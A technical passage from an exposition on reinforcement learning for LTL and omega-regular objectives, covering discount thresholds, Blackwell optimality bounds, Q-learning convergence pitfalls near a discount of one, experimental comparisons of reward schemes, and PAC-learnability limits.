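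The threshold for a faithful scheme can be lower than the Blackwell threshold. Two policies may have the same satisfaction probability but different numbers of transient accepting visits on failing runs. As $\zeta$ tends to one, the policy with more such visits may be the only Blackwell optimal one, but a faithful scheme can return either. For ordinary rewards, the closer analogue of faithfulness is average-reward optimality, which every Blackwell optimal policy also achieves.

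In an example from work on language models, the discount factor must be closer to one when the policies' success probabilities are closer together. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer so that a model reaches it in fewer steps. The goal is to find the shortest answers among the most accurate policies, but a discount factor that is too low favours shorter, less accurate ones. In the paper's small example, one policy always succeeds in three or four steps, and another succeeds in two steps with probability $p$. If three and four steps are equally likely, the discount factor must exceed 0.932 for $p=0.9$ and 0.9933 for $p=0.99$ to favour the more accurate policy.

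Ayoub and colleagues note that a single discount is enough for any finite collection of problems, because the largest of finitely many thresholds is still below one. The same is true of $\zeta$. For failing loops with $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 and $p=1/2$, any $\zeta$ above $1/1.001$ is enough. If the collection includes a loop for every positive $\varepsilon$, there is no largest threshold.

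### Bounds from the roots of polynomials

Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an explicit upper bound, below one, on the Blackwell discount factor. By Cramer's rule, the discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The ranking of two policies can change only at a value of $\gamma$ where their values are equal, and this $\gamma$ is a root of a polynomial. They show that this polynomial also has a root at $\gamma=1$. A 1979 theorem of Rump gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients, so the last change in ranking before $\gamma=1$ must be at least that far from one.

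They assume that all transition probabilities and rewards are multiples of $1/m$, and that the rewards are at most $r_\infty/m$ in absolute value. For an MDP with $n$ states, they prove that the Blackwell discount factor is below $1-\eta$, where

$$\eta=\frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N},\qquad N=2n-1,\qquad L=2n\,r_\infty\,m^{2n}\,4^n.$$

The number of digits of $\eta$ grows roughly with $n^2\log m$. Linear programming can therefore find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time when the model is known, even though the discount is extremely close to one. A learner that works from samples cannot use this method.

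Later papers replaced $n^2$ with $n$. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, bound the coefficients of the polynomials more tightly. They also use the fact that the proof only needs to bound the distance between a root and 1, whereas Rump's theorem bounds the distance between any two roots. With integer rewards of size at most $W$ and probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$, they prove that $\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ never needs to be larger than the order of $n(1+\log M)+\log W$.

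The sharpest bound so far comes from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. Instead of comparing every pair of policies, they compare only pairs that differ in a single state. This is sufficient because a policy that no such single change can improve is already optimal. They replace $\gamma$ by the interest rate $\rho=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and show that the relevant polynomials in $\rho$ have degree at most $n-1$ and integer coefficients no larger than

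$$H=2W M^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

At a root $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the higher terms must cancel the lowest nonzero term. The coefficient of that lowest term is at least 1 in absolute value, so $1<H(\rho+\rho^2+\cdots)$, which gives $\rho>1/(1+H)$. So a discount is high enough if its $\rho$ is below $1/(1+H)$.

The bounds can be compared with exact thresholds in the two failing loops. Every step in these loops is accepting and the initial move delays both actions equally, so an ordinary discount has the same threshold as $\zeta$. The table assumes an alternative that succeeds with probability 1/2. It gives the exact threshold's distance from one and the distance that each bound guarantees is small enough.

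| Loop | States | Exact distance | 2023 bound | 2025 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with probability 0.01 per step | 4 | 0.0099 | $10^{-140}$ | $9\times10^{-19}$ | $5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Fails after 20 heads in a row | 23 | $4.8\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-1362}$ | $8\times10^{-37}$ | $4\times10^{-14}$ |

The bounds have improved greatly in three years, but the newest is still about 200,000 times too strict for the first loop and about ten million times too strict for the second.

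These bounds apply to an ordinary discount on every step. For the sink scheme with a fixed $\zeta$, they show how close $\gamma$ must be to one if the learner also discounts by time. $M$ must then cover the probabilities of the augmented MDP, including the factors $\zeta$ and $1-\zeta$. When some steps are not accepting, these bounds don't apply directly to $\zeta$, but the cruder bound $1/(nM^{3n})$ does.

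### Why the exponential cannot go away

Allamigeon and colleagues also construct MDPs that show how much room for improvement remains. In the starting state, the learner can rest at no cost or pay $2W-1$ for an attempt. An attempt succeeds only after $n-1$ lucky steps in a row, each with probability $1/M$, and any unlucky step sends the learner back to the start. After a successful attempt, it receives 1 per step forever. A farsighted learner keeps trying, but one that discounts too heavily rests. The preference changes where

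$$(2W-1)\,M^{n-1}\rho\,(1+\rho)^{n-2}=1,$$

so $1/(1-\gamma)$ must be at least about $(2W-1)M^{n-1}$. With $M=2$, a cost of 1 per attempt and 21 states, $1-\gamma$ has to be below about one in a million. This is the coin-toss loop in reverse, with a permanent reward in place of the trap after the run of heads.

Earlier examples had needed $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the order of $2^{n/3}$. The new one has the same factor $M^{n-1}$ as the upper bound, so the dependence on the precision of the probabilities is essentially settled. For deterministic MDPs, the known bounds on $1/(1-\gamma)$ grow only like $\exp(c\sqrt n\log n)$ for some constant $c$. (Allamigeon and colleagues state this growth in their introduction without the restriction to deterministic models, but it can't hold in general, because $2^{n/3}$ eventually exceeds it.)

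Similar bounds appear in reductions between games with different objectives. Stochastic parity games reduce to discounted games through average-payoff games, and the last step needs a discount at which optimal discounted play also has the best average payoff. As Gaubert and colleagues recount, Andersson and Miltersen used such a threshold in 2009 to reduce average-payoff stochastic games to discounted ones with only polynomial overhead. At their threshold, $\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ is of order $n\log n+n^2\log\max(W,M)$, so the discount has polynomially many digits, which is enough for the reduction. Being able to write the discount down this briefly doesn't make the games easy to solve, because the best known algorithms for discounted games take a number of operations roughly proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

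### What ordinary models need

Most models are far from these worst cases, and exponential requirements arise only in stochastic environments. If the environment is deterministic, every positional policy satisfies the objective with probability 0 or 1. If some policy is certain to succeed, every $\zeta$ is faithful; otherwise, all policies are equally bad. With two discounts, $1-\gamma_B=1/(2n)$ and $1-\gamma=1/(8n^2)$ suffice, because a failing run makes fewer than $n$ accepting visits and a successful one returns to an accepting state within $n$ steps.

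Return times are often a better guide than the number of states. Gaubert and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Akian and Gaubert for ordinary rewards. If the run reaches some fixed state from every other state within $N$ steps on average, whatever the policy, a discount of $1-1/N$ is enough for average-reward optimality. A warehouse with 10,000 states might have $N=200$. But an MDP with both a trap and a policy that can avoid it forever has no such fixed state, so this result rarely helps where transient accepting visits are a danger.

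The published experiments suggest that many test problems need no threshold for $\zeta$ in theory. Hahn and colleagues list 21 models in their 2018 experiments, and in 19 of them some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. One of the other two, a small frozen lake, has a best probability of 0.823, but its objective is only to reach a target. With the usual automaton, a run starts taking accepting transitions only after reaching the target and then takes them forever, so the sink gives every policy its correct value. The last model, with a best probability of 0.5, is the only one that could have needed a particular $\zeta$.

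A worst-case bound would have been useless for the larger of the two tasks that Bozkurt and colleagues studied. Its product has 940 states, and the probabilities of the robot's moves are multiples of 0.1. If a designer used the sink with $\zeta=0.99$ and discounted by time, the 2026 bound would require $1-\gamma$ to be about $10^{-3100}$. Bozkurt and colleagues used $1-\gamma=10^{-5}$ with their own scheme and reported a policy that carries out the task.

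These test problems are mostly small grids and games in which mishaps happen often enough for a learner to notice them. A dangerous model does not have to be larger, because the failing loop has only four states whatever the failure rate.

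## Running a learner with a parameter near one

Even when the parameter is above its threshold, the learner has to find the best policy from samples. A parameter close to one makes informative rewards rare or corrections small, and it removes most of the discounting that the standard convergence proof for Q-learning relies on.

### The update for each scheme

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the best expected reward after taking action $a$ once in product state $x$. Write $V(y)=\max_b Q(y,b)$ for the estimated value of state $y$. When the learner takes $a$ in $x$ and arrives in $y$, it computes a target $G$ and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

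$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(x,a)+\eta\,G.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The usual target is $G=r+\gamma V(y)$, where $r$ is the reward just received, or $G=r if the episode has ended. The update uses no transition probabilities. To keep exploring, the learner occasionally takes a random action instead of the one with the highest estimate.

The reward schemes differ only in the target:

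| Scheme | Target after an accepting transition | Target after any other |
|---|---|---|
| Sink reward | 1 with probability $1-\zeta$, and the episode ends; otherwise $\gamma V(y)$ | $\gamma V(y)$ |
| Reward 1 per accepting transition, with the coin | 1 with probability $1-\zeta$, and the episode ends; otherwise $1+\gamma V(y)$ | $\gamma V(y)$ |
| ζ-biased discount | $1+\zeta\gamma V(y)$ | $\gamma V(y)$ |
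| Two discounts | $1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B V(y)$ | $\gamma V(y)$ |

In the two-discount scheme, the first column applies when the state $x$ is accepting. For a parity condition, the target is 1 if the transition ends the episode with a win, 0 if it ends the episode with a loss, and $\gamma V(y)$ otherwise.

As Hahn and colleagues recount, Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if $\gamma$ is below one, the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The proof relies on contraction, meaning that replacing every estimate with its average target would multiply the largest error by at most $\gamma$. But the theory of the first three schemes assumes $\gamma=1$, where this argument fails.

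### Estimates that never fall

At $\gamma=1$, the target after a non-accepting transition is $V(y)$, the estimate for the next state $y$. Updates inside an end component without accepting transitions therefore use only the estimates for that component's states, and if these all equal the same constant, the updates don't change them.

Xuan and colleagues give an example with one decision. One action leads to an accepting state that loops forever, and the other leads to a non-accepting state that loops forever. The Bellman equation, which sets each state's value equal to its average target, gives the accepting state the value 1 but allows any value for the non-accepting state. If a learner estimates the non-accepting state's value as 2, it picks the action that leads there and is certain to fail.

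Bozkurt and colleagues warn of an extreme case with the sink reward, in which every estimate starts at 1 and the learner learns nothing. Every target is then also 1, whether it comes from the sink or from another estimate, so no estimate ever falls.

Starting at 0 gives traps their correct value, but the learned value can still be wrong in a state where the learner can wait. Hahn and colleagues describe a state with two actions, waiting and gambling. Waiting leads back to the same state without an accepting transition. Gambling takes an accepting transition that returns to the state with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to a dead end. With $\zeta=1/2$, a gamble reaches the sink with probability 1/2 and returns with probability 1/4, so the true value $v$ satisfies $v=1/2+v/4$, which gives $v=2/3$.

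Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\eta=1/2$. If the first three gambles end in the sink, the estimate for gambling rises to 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. If the learner then waits three times, the estimate for waiting rises to 49/64, or about 0.77. Later failures lower the estimate for gambling, but the estimate for waiting never falls, because its target is the larger of the two estimates. The state's estimated value therefore never drops below 49/64.

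Hahn and colleagues show that, with a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the estimates almost surely grow to infinity, although the true value is 4/3. Each gamble that returns to the state can raise the estimate for gambling, and waiting then preserves part of the gain.

Such waiting states are common in a product with an LDBA, because the LDBA has no accepting transitions before the jump. The robot is in an end component of this kind while it moves between the corridor and the dock with its automaton still in $q_0$.

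### When the Bellman equation has one solution

Xuan and colleagues study the two-discount equation for a fixed policy. If $\gamma<1$, its only solution is the true value function, because every state discounts its successors, which makes the equation a contraction. If $\gamma=1$, the solution is unique if it is required to be 0 in every rejecting recurrent class. Their proof starts with chains that have no rejecting classes and reduces each to a smaller chain on its accepting states, with the probabilities of going from one accepting state to the next. Each step of the smaller chain is discounted by $\gamma_B$, so the values of the accepting states are unique, and they determine the values of all other states. A similar argument covers the general case, with the values in rejecting classes fixed at 0.

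*Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* gives a procedure that finds this solution when the transition probabilities are known. It starts with all estimates at 0 and repeatedly replaces each one by its average target under the policy. The estimates in rejecting classes then stay at 0 automatically. Let $n'$ be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes and $p_{\min}$ the smallest positive transition probability. At $\gamma=1$, the largest error after $k$ rounds of updates is at most

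$$\big(1-(1-\gamma_B)\,p_{\min}^{\,n'}\big)^{\lfloor k/(n'+1)\rfloor}$$

times the largest true value. A single round may leave the largest error unchanged. But from each of the $n'$ states, a run has some chance of reaching an accepting state or a rejecting class within $n'$ steps, so every error shrinks after $n'+1$ rounds.

In the paper's example, a deterministic chain of three states with $\gamma_B=0.99$, the error falls by 1% over the first three rounds and then by 1% every two rounds. It drops below 0.01 after about 900 rounds, which would take about 92,000 rounds with $\gamma_B=0.9999$. The general guarantee is far weaker in random environments, where it requires about $5\times10^{13}$ rounds with $\gamma_B=0.99$, $n'=10$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$.

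Both results assume a fixed policy, whereas Q-learning changes its policy as it learns. The paper leaves this case to future work, and notes that a new policy may have different rejecting classes. In this case, setting the value of every trap to 0 does not guarantee that the equation for the best value has a unique solution. Suppose the learner can either wait or jump, and the jump succeeds with probability 0.8. The equation is then $V=\max(V,0.8)$, and every number from 0.8 upwards solves it.

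If the model is known, value iteration from 0 still finds the right solution. It repeatedly replaces each estimate with the average target of the best action. After $k$ rounds, the estimate is the best expected reward any policy can collect in $k$ steps, and this rises to the true value, which is the smallest solution. But if a learner works from samples, a lucky streak can lift an estimate above the true value, and at $\gamma=1$ there may be no update that lowers it again.

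### A discount on every step, and the order of limits

A discount $\gamma<1$ on every step removes the false solutions. The equation for the state with the jump becomes $V=\max(\gamma V,0.8)$, whose only solution is 0.8. Bozkurt and colleagues keep $\gamma$ below one for this reason.

The correction is very weak, however, when $\gamma$ is close to one. In a trap with a single loop, each visit multiplies the estimate by $1-\eta(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, an estimate that starts at 1 needs about 693,000 visits to fall to one half. Starting estimates at 0 therefore still matters in practice.

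Hahn and colleagues express the danger as an order of limits. Learning gives the right result if the learning rate goes to 0 first and $\gamma$ goes to 1 afterwards, but not the other way round:

$$\lim_{\gamma\uparrow1}\,\lim_{\eta\downarrow0}\ \text{works},\qquad \lim_{\eta\downarrow0}\,\lim_{\gamma\uparrow1}\ \text{does not}.$$

Their example with waiting and gambling explains the difference. If $\gamma$ is first set to 1 and the learning rate is fixed, however small, a long enough streak of gambles that end in the sink will eventually occur and push the estimate for gambling almost to 1. If the learner then waits often enough, the estimate for waiting also comes close to 1 and never falls. The state's estimated value therefore tends to 1 over time for every learning rate, and making the rate smaller afterwards does not bring it to 2/3.

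Now suppose we fix $\gamma<1$ first and then lower the learning rate $\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ averages over more gambles, so large overestimates become rare, and the discount gradually removes those that do occur. As $\eta$ tends to 0, the estimate settles at the discounted value $2/(4-\gamma)$, which tends to the correct 2/3 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. A designer who moves $\gamma$ closer to one should therefore also lower the learning rate and train for longer.

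### Q-learning without a discount

Another way to make Q-learning converge is to keep $\gamma=1$ and exclude the troublesome end components. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, do this for reaching a target. They assume that no end component contains a non-terminal state, so every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1. Their undiscounted Q-learning algorithm, Quasar, fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other terminal states at 0, and starts all remaining estimates at 0. They prove that these estimates converge to the true probabilities of reaching the target.

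The proof uses the expected time until termination, instead of a discount, to show that errors shrink. Let $T(x)$ be the largest expected number of steps from $x$ to a terminal state under any policy. Each step takes one unit of time, so the average of $T$ over the next states is at most $T(x)-1$. If the error at every state $x$ is at most $c\,T(x)$ for some number $c$, then after one exact round of updates it is at most $c\,(T(x)-1)$. Each round therefore multiplies $c$ by at most $1-1/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest value of $T$. The noise from sampling averages out if the learning rates shrink suitably.

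The same calculation shows the drawback of a high $\zeta$. With the sink reward, a policy that takes one accepting transition every $k$ steps needs $k/(1-\zeta)$ steps on average to reach the sink. For $k=10$ and $\zeta=0.9999$, this is 100,000 steps, so the guaranteed contraction is no stronger than that of an ordinary discount of 0.99999.

The sink construction meets the assumption of Chang and Bansal only in part. No end component of the augmented MDP can contain an accepting transition, since each such transition may lead to the sink, but traps and waiting loops remain. Chang and Bansal note that a standard procedure can collapse each maximal end component into a single state, so they regard their case as a building block for all MDPs. But this procedure requires knowing which transitions are possible, which a model-free learner does not know. They name arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing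 next step. Their algorithm has no parameter like $\zeta$, but it applies only after someone has turned the omega-regular objective into a target, either by analysing the graph or by adding the sink and choosing $\zeta$.

Quasar was tested on nine models from a standard verification benchmark, with five runs per model and a limit of 36 hours. For three models, the end components were collapsed first. The better of two versions stores each episode and then updates backwards from the end. On the six models where the best probability is 1, this version found practically exact values for the starting state within 5 to 215 samples. The model-based algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues kept its error below 0.01 on only two of the nine models, after 28 million and 930 million samples.

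The six models with probability 1 are especially favourable to the method because Quasar uses a learning rate of 1 the first time it updates an estimate. A single successful episode can therefore set every new estimate along its path to 1. That is correct when success is certain, but a lucky episode would have the same effect if the true probability were 0.01. Of the other models, the method needed about ten thousand samples on the one with a best probability of 0.551 and about ten million on the one with 0.5. On the last, the true probability is about 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 was already accurate enough.

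The order of the updates made a large difference. In one model, the target is 76 steps from the start, and the version without backward updates still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples, even though every episode reached the target. Sink rewards can have the same problem, because a reward at the end of a long episode must propagate back through many states.

### How rare the reward becomes

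An episode of 80 steps contains at most 80 accepting transitions, so it reaches the sink with probability at most $1-\zeta^{80}$. The table gives this bound and the maximum average number of rewards from 20,000 such episodes.

| $\zeta$ | Accepting transitions before the reward, on average | Episodes of 80 steps that reach the sink, at most | Rewards in 20,000 episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
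| 0.99 | 100 | 55% | 11,050 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 1,538 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 159 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 0.08% | 16 |

A state with a single accepting loop has a true value of 1. Each reward moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way to 1, and visits without a reward leave it unchanged. With $\eta=0.1$, the estimate needs 44 rewards to rise from 0 to within 0.01 of the true value. This takes about 4,400 accepting transitions at $\zeta=0.99$ and about 440,000 at $\zeta=0.9999$.

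The ζ-biased discount gives a reward at every accepting transition, but it hardly shortens this wait. Each visit to the loop closes a fraction $\eta(1-\zeta)$ of the gap between the estimate and its limit $1/(1-\zeta)$. At $\zeta=0.9999$ and $\eta=0.1$, the estimate comes within 1% of its limit after about 460,000 visits. Because the rewards are frequent, though, the learner needs only one visit to find that the accepting loop is worth more than a loop without reward.

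When an episode reaches its time limit, the target at the last step should still include $V(y)$, since the run could have continued. If the software treats the time limit as a real end, it uses a target of 0 instead. In the accepting loop, with episodes of 80 steps and $\zeta=0.9999$, about one visit in 80 then has a target of 0, and the average estimate settles near 0.008 instead of 1. The estimate is this low because each step is much more likely to reach the time limit, which is counted as a loss, than to produce the reward.

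### Noise and standard software

The sink reward and the reward of 1 per accepting transition both use the coin, but the coin causes noise in different places. Let $v$ be the probability of reaching the sink from the next state, and multiply the second scheme's values by $1-\zeta$ to put them on the same scale. At $\gamma=1$, and with correct estimates, the standard deviation that the coin adds to the target of an accepting transition is

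$$\sqrt{\zeta(1-\zeta)}\,(1-v)\quad\text{for the sink reward},\qquad \sqrt{\zeta(1-\zeta)}\,v\quad\text{for the reward of 1}.$$

Where success is certain, $v=1$, and the sink reward has no noise from the coin because its target is 1 whether or not the episode ends. The reward of 1 per accepting transition is noisiest in these states, with noise of about 0.1 at $\zeta=0.99$. Q-learning takes the largest of several noisy estimates, which biases its values upwards, so with this second reward it tends to overestimate the values of the states that matter most. The ζ-biased discount and the two-discount scheme have no coin, so they add no such noise.

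The schemes with the coin are easier to use with standard software because they change only the rewards and when episodes end, so a designer can combine them with any learning program. The other two need a variable discount, which takes only a small change to the update in tabular Q-learning. A designer who can make this change has good reason to prefer the ζ-biased discount, which gives frequent rewards and needs no coin.

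### The first experiments

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues studied the effect of $\zeta$ on "deferred", their model with two chains of 20 states. In theory, every $\zeta$ is faithful for this model. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of $\zeta$ and averaged five runs.

For small $\zeta$, the learned policy satisfied the objective with probability 0.5, because the estimates for the two chains were too close to tell apart and the program chooses at random between actions that look equally good. As $\zeta$ rose, the probability jumped to 1. For example, if the program treated estimates within 0.01 of each other as equal and the estimates were exact, the jump would occur at about $\zeta=0.79$, where $\zeta^{20}=0.01$.

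The estimate for the failing chain continued to fall and reached 0 at $\zeta=0.9999$, where the exact value is 0.002. At that setting, the learner still chose correctly, even though the 20,000 episodes could produce only about 160 rewards on average. But this model has a single decision, and the learner can try each option thousands of times.

A year later, Bozkurt and colleagues tested the two-discount scheme on two grid worlds, where a robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. In both, they trained for 100,000 episodes with $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, and gradually lowered the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.001.

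In the first study, the robot has to settle in one of several safe cells without entering an unsafe one. The product has 80 states, and each episode starts in a random state and lasts 100 steps. From one corner, the shortest route to a safe cell has a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy takes a longer route that succeeds with probability 1.

The estimated probabilities were close to the true ones except in two cells next to unsafe ones. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute these errors to the variance of the return. In those cells the return is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.4. A constant learning rate of 0.1 would leave an error of about 0.09 in the estimate, and a rate of 0.001 would leave an error of about 0.009. Small learning rates are therefore useful even where waiting loops have no effect.

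The second study has 940 product states and episodes of 1,000 steps. The robot must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. If the baby wakes up, the robot must notify an adult. Bozkurt and colleagues present the learned policy for the four automaton states that the robot visited most often, and in those states the policy carries out the task as intended. The two studies show that the scheme can work with a discount very close to one, but neither compares it with another scheme.

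### A comparison of four schemes

In 2020, Hahn and colleagues compared four schemes: the sink reward, the reward of 1 per accepting transition with the coin, the ζ-biased discount, and a reward of 1 per accepting transition with only an ordinary discount. All runs used Q-learning with $\gamma=0.99999$, though lower discounts gave very similar results. For each of eleven models, they varied $\zeta$, the exploration rate, the learning rate and the number and length of episodes, with three runs per setting. The 207,900 runs took more than 100 days of processor time.

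They first kept only the settings whose average estimate for the starting state was within 5% of the highest achievable reward, which they estimated from the runs. They then used a model checker and kept only the settings whose learned policies came within 1% of the best satisfaction probability. The table gives the fastest time in seconds among the remaining settings for five of the models.

| Model | Product states | Sink reward | Reward 1 with coin | ζ-biased discount | Simple reward |
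|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| riskReward | 8 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| grid5x5 | 75 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| frozenLarge | 192 | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| windyStoch | 260 | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| othergrid6 | 352 | 1.17 | 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |

The sink reward was faster than the ζ-biased discount on seven of the eleven models and slower on four, but the ζ-biased discount was more reliable. A user without a model checker can apply only the first filter. The fastest setting that passed this filter gave a suboptimal policy on two models with the ζ-biased discount, six with the sink reward, and seven with the reward of 1 and the coin. Hahn and colleagues attribute the ζ-biased discount's advantage over the sink reward to its lower variance.

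With the reward of 1 and the coin, the learner overestimated the value of the starting state by a factor of up to about 3.5, as the noise in that reward would suggest. Hahn and colleagues recommend trying double Q-learning, a variant whose estimates are biased downwards instead of upwards.

The simple reward was slow but, surprisingly, passed the second filter on every model. On riskReward, the earlier choice between the certain action $A$ and the gamble $B$, passing is a sign of unfinished learning. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, $B$ is worth about 90,000 and $A$ about 50,000, so a converged learner would choose $B$. The learner in the experiment chose $A$, and Hahn and colleagues conclude that it had not found the policy with the highest reward. More training could have made its behaviour worse by leading it to choose $B$.

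All eleven models come from the 2018 experiments and are among those that in theory need no threshold for $\zeta$, so the experiment does not test whether $\zeta$ is above its threshold. Its times show how fast and reliably the schemes learn when even a low $\zeta$ is correct.

### Learning for every automaton state at once

Because a learner knows the automaton, it can use each step of the robot to update its estimates for every automaton state. Voloshin and colleagues do this with counterfactual experience replay, which they combine with eventual discounting. The technique that Shao and Kwiatkowska added to their counter uses the same idea. The automaton in the second study of Bozkurt and colleagues has 47 states, so one step of the robot would provide up to 47 updates instead of one.

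Counterfactual replay helps when rewards are rare. For example, if the robot stays at the dock with its automaton still in $q_0$, an ordinary learner updates only the estimate for staying in (dock, $q_0$), without a reward. With counterfactual replay, the same step also counts as an accepting transition at (dock, $q_1$), so the learner can find out that jumping at the dock is worthwhile before it has ever jumped. The method suits Q-learning because Q-learning updates don't require transitions to come from the current policy.

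Voloshin and colleagues also ran experiments in continuous domains, but they could not compute the satisfaction probabilities of the learned policies there, so it is unknown how close those policies came to the best possible probability. Replay also provides no new information about the environment. If a loop fails once in a million steps, the robot still has to spend about a million steps in it before it sees a failure, however many automaton states the program updates at each step.

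## Choosing the parameter when the dynamics are unknown

In general, no fixed amount of exploration is enough to estimate $f_{\max}$ and $\delta$ and set $\zeta$ from them. As Chang and Bansal point out, nobody can therefore certify a fixed choice of $\zeta$ in advance. A designer can either assume something about the environment or keep raising $\zeta$ during learning, without knowing when the policy will become good.

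### What a finite sample cannot rule out

In the earlier choice between a loop that accepts at every step and an action $b$ that succeeds with probability 1/2, the loop's satisfaction probability is 1 if it never fails and 0 if it fails with probability $\varepsilon > 0$ per step. Over $m$ steps, these two versions of the loop produce identical data with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and a million steps, this is about 0.99.

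Suppose a learner picks $b$ with probability $c$ after seeing no failure in $m$ steps. If the loop is perfect, the learner errs with probability $c$. If the loop is faulty, the learner errs with probability at least $(1-c)\,r$, where $r=(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For any $c$, at least one of these error probabilities is $r/(1+r)$ or more, which is 0.497 in the example. Either error lowers the satisfaction probability by 1/2.

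After $m$ steps without a failure, a statistician can exclude values of the failure rate $\varepsilon$ above about $3/m$ with 95% confidence. But a faithful $\zeta$ requires $1-\zeta$ to be slightly below $\varepsilon$, so the designer needs to know how small a positive $\varepsilon$ could be, and these data give no such lower bound. If the loop has instead failed ten times in a million steps, the failure rate is about $10^{-5}$, and $1-\zeta=10^{-6}$ is safe for this choice.

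The problem therefore comes from transitions that the learner has never seen. Palasamudram and colleagues recall that the set of states from which some policy is certain to succeed depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. The learner knows that a transition is possible after observing it once, but it cannot prove from finitely many observations that an unseen transition is impossible.

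### Which objectives have finite-sample guarantees

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turn this observation into a theorem about every LTL formula. They require an algorithm to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For every tolerance $\tau>0$ and every $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, it must return, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\tau$ of the best. It must do this in every finite MDP with every labelling, and the number of transitions it samples must be polynomial in $1/\tau$, $1/\kappa$ and the numbers of states and actions. The polynomial's coefficients may depend on the formula. Computing time is unlimited, and the returned policy may use the whole history.

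By the theorem, such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed horizon $H$, the first $H$ letters of any word determine whether the word satisfies it. For example, "$a$ holds now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually $a$", "always $a$" and "infinitely often $a$" are not.

The proof of impossibility uses pairs of MDPs that look alike. In the first MDP of the simplest pair, the learner starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a goal with probability $p$, the other leads to a trap with probability $p$, and otherwise the run stays in the same state. The second MDP is the same with the actions swapped. For the objective "eventually reach the goal", repeating the right action succeeds with probability 1 and repeating the wrong one succeeds with probability 0.

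With probability $(1-p)^N$, a learner that samples $N$ transitions from the starting state never leaves it. It then has no information about which action is which, and for any tolerance below 1/2 no policy is good enough in both MDPs. In at least one of them, the learner therefore fails with probability at least $\frac12(1-p)^N$. Requiring this to be at most $\kappa$ gives

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\kappa)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

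For $\kappa=0.1$, this is about 1,600 transitions at $p=0.001$ and 1.6 million at $p=10^{-6}$. The number grows without limit as $p$ tends to 0, even though the MDPs always have three states and two actions. So no bound that depends only on $\tau$, $\kappa$ and the size of the model can hold, whether or not it is polynomial. The argument also applies to a learner with a generative model, which is a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

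To cover other formulas, Yang and colleagues relabel the states. For "infinitely often $a$, never $b$", they can label the start and the goal $a$ and the trap $b$. With probability 1, a run then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the goal. They prove that every non-finitary formula allows such a relabelling, with chains of states replacing single states where necessary.

This is consistent with the threshold theorem, which guarantees a suitable $\zeta$ for each finite MDP. The PAC theorem shows that no single sample size works for all MDPs. In the look-alike pair, every $\zeta$ is faithful, as it is for any objective of reaching a target, but the designer still cannot say how long to train.

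In a finite MDP, a parameter above the threshold makes the reward scheme's best policies optimal for the formula, but the designer cannot tell whether the parameter has passed the threshold. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls such schemes "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives because their best policies become optimal for the formula in an "unreachable limit" of their parameters, which is too pessimistic a description for finite MDPs.

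Yang and colleagues conjecture that these objectives are PAC-learnable at any fixed setting of their parameters, as ordinary discounted rewards are. The look-alike pair refutes this for the sink reward without a discount on time, because at every $\zeta$ the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the same lower bound applies. With two discounts, both below one, the right action is worth

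$$\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99999$ and $p=10^{-6}$, the two actions differ in discounted value by only 0.09. A learner with a tolerance of 0.1 therefore meets its guarantee even if it picks the action that leads to the trap. Discounting makes a finite-sample guarantee possible because very rare events then have almost no effect on the value.

Replacing the objective with a finitary one has a similar effect. If the loop only has to accept for 1,000 steps, a per-step failure rate of $10^{-6}$ lowers its satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.999, so a learner that overlooks the fault loses almost nothing.

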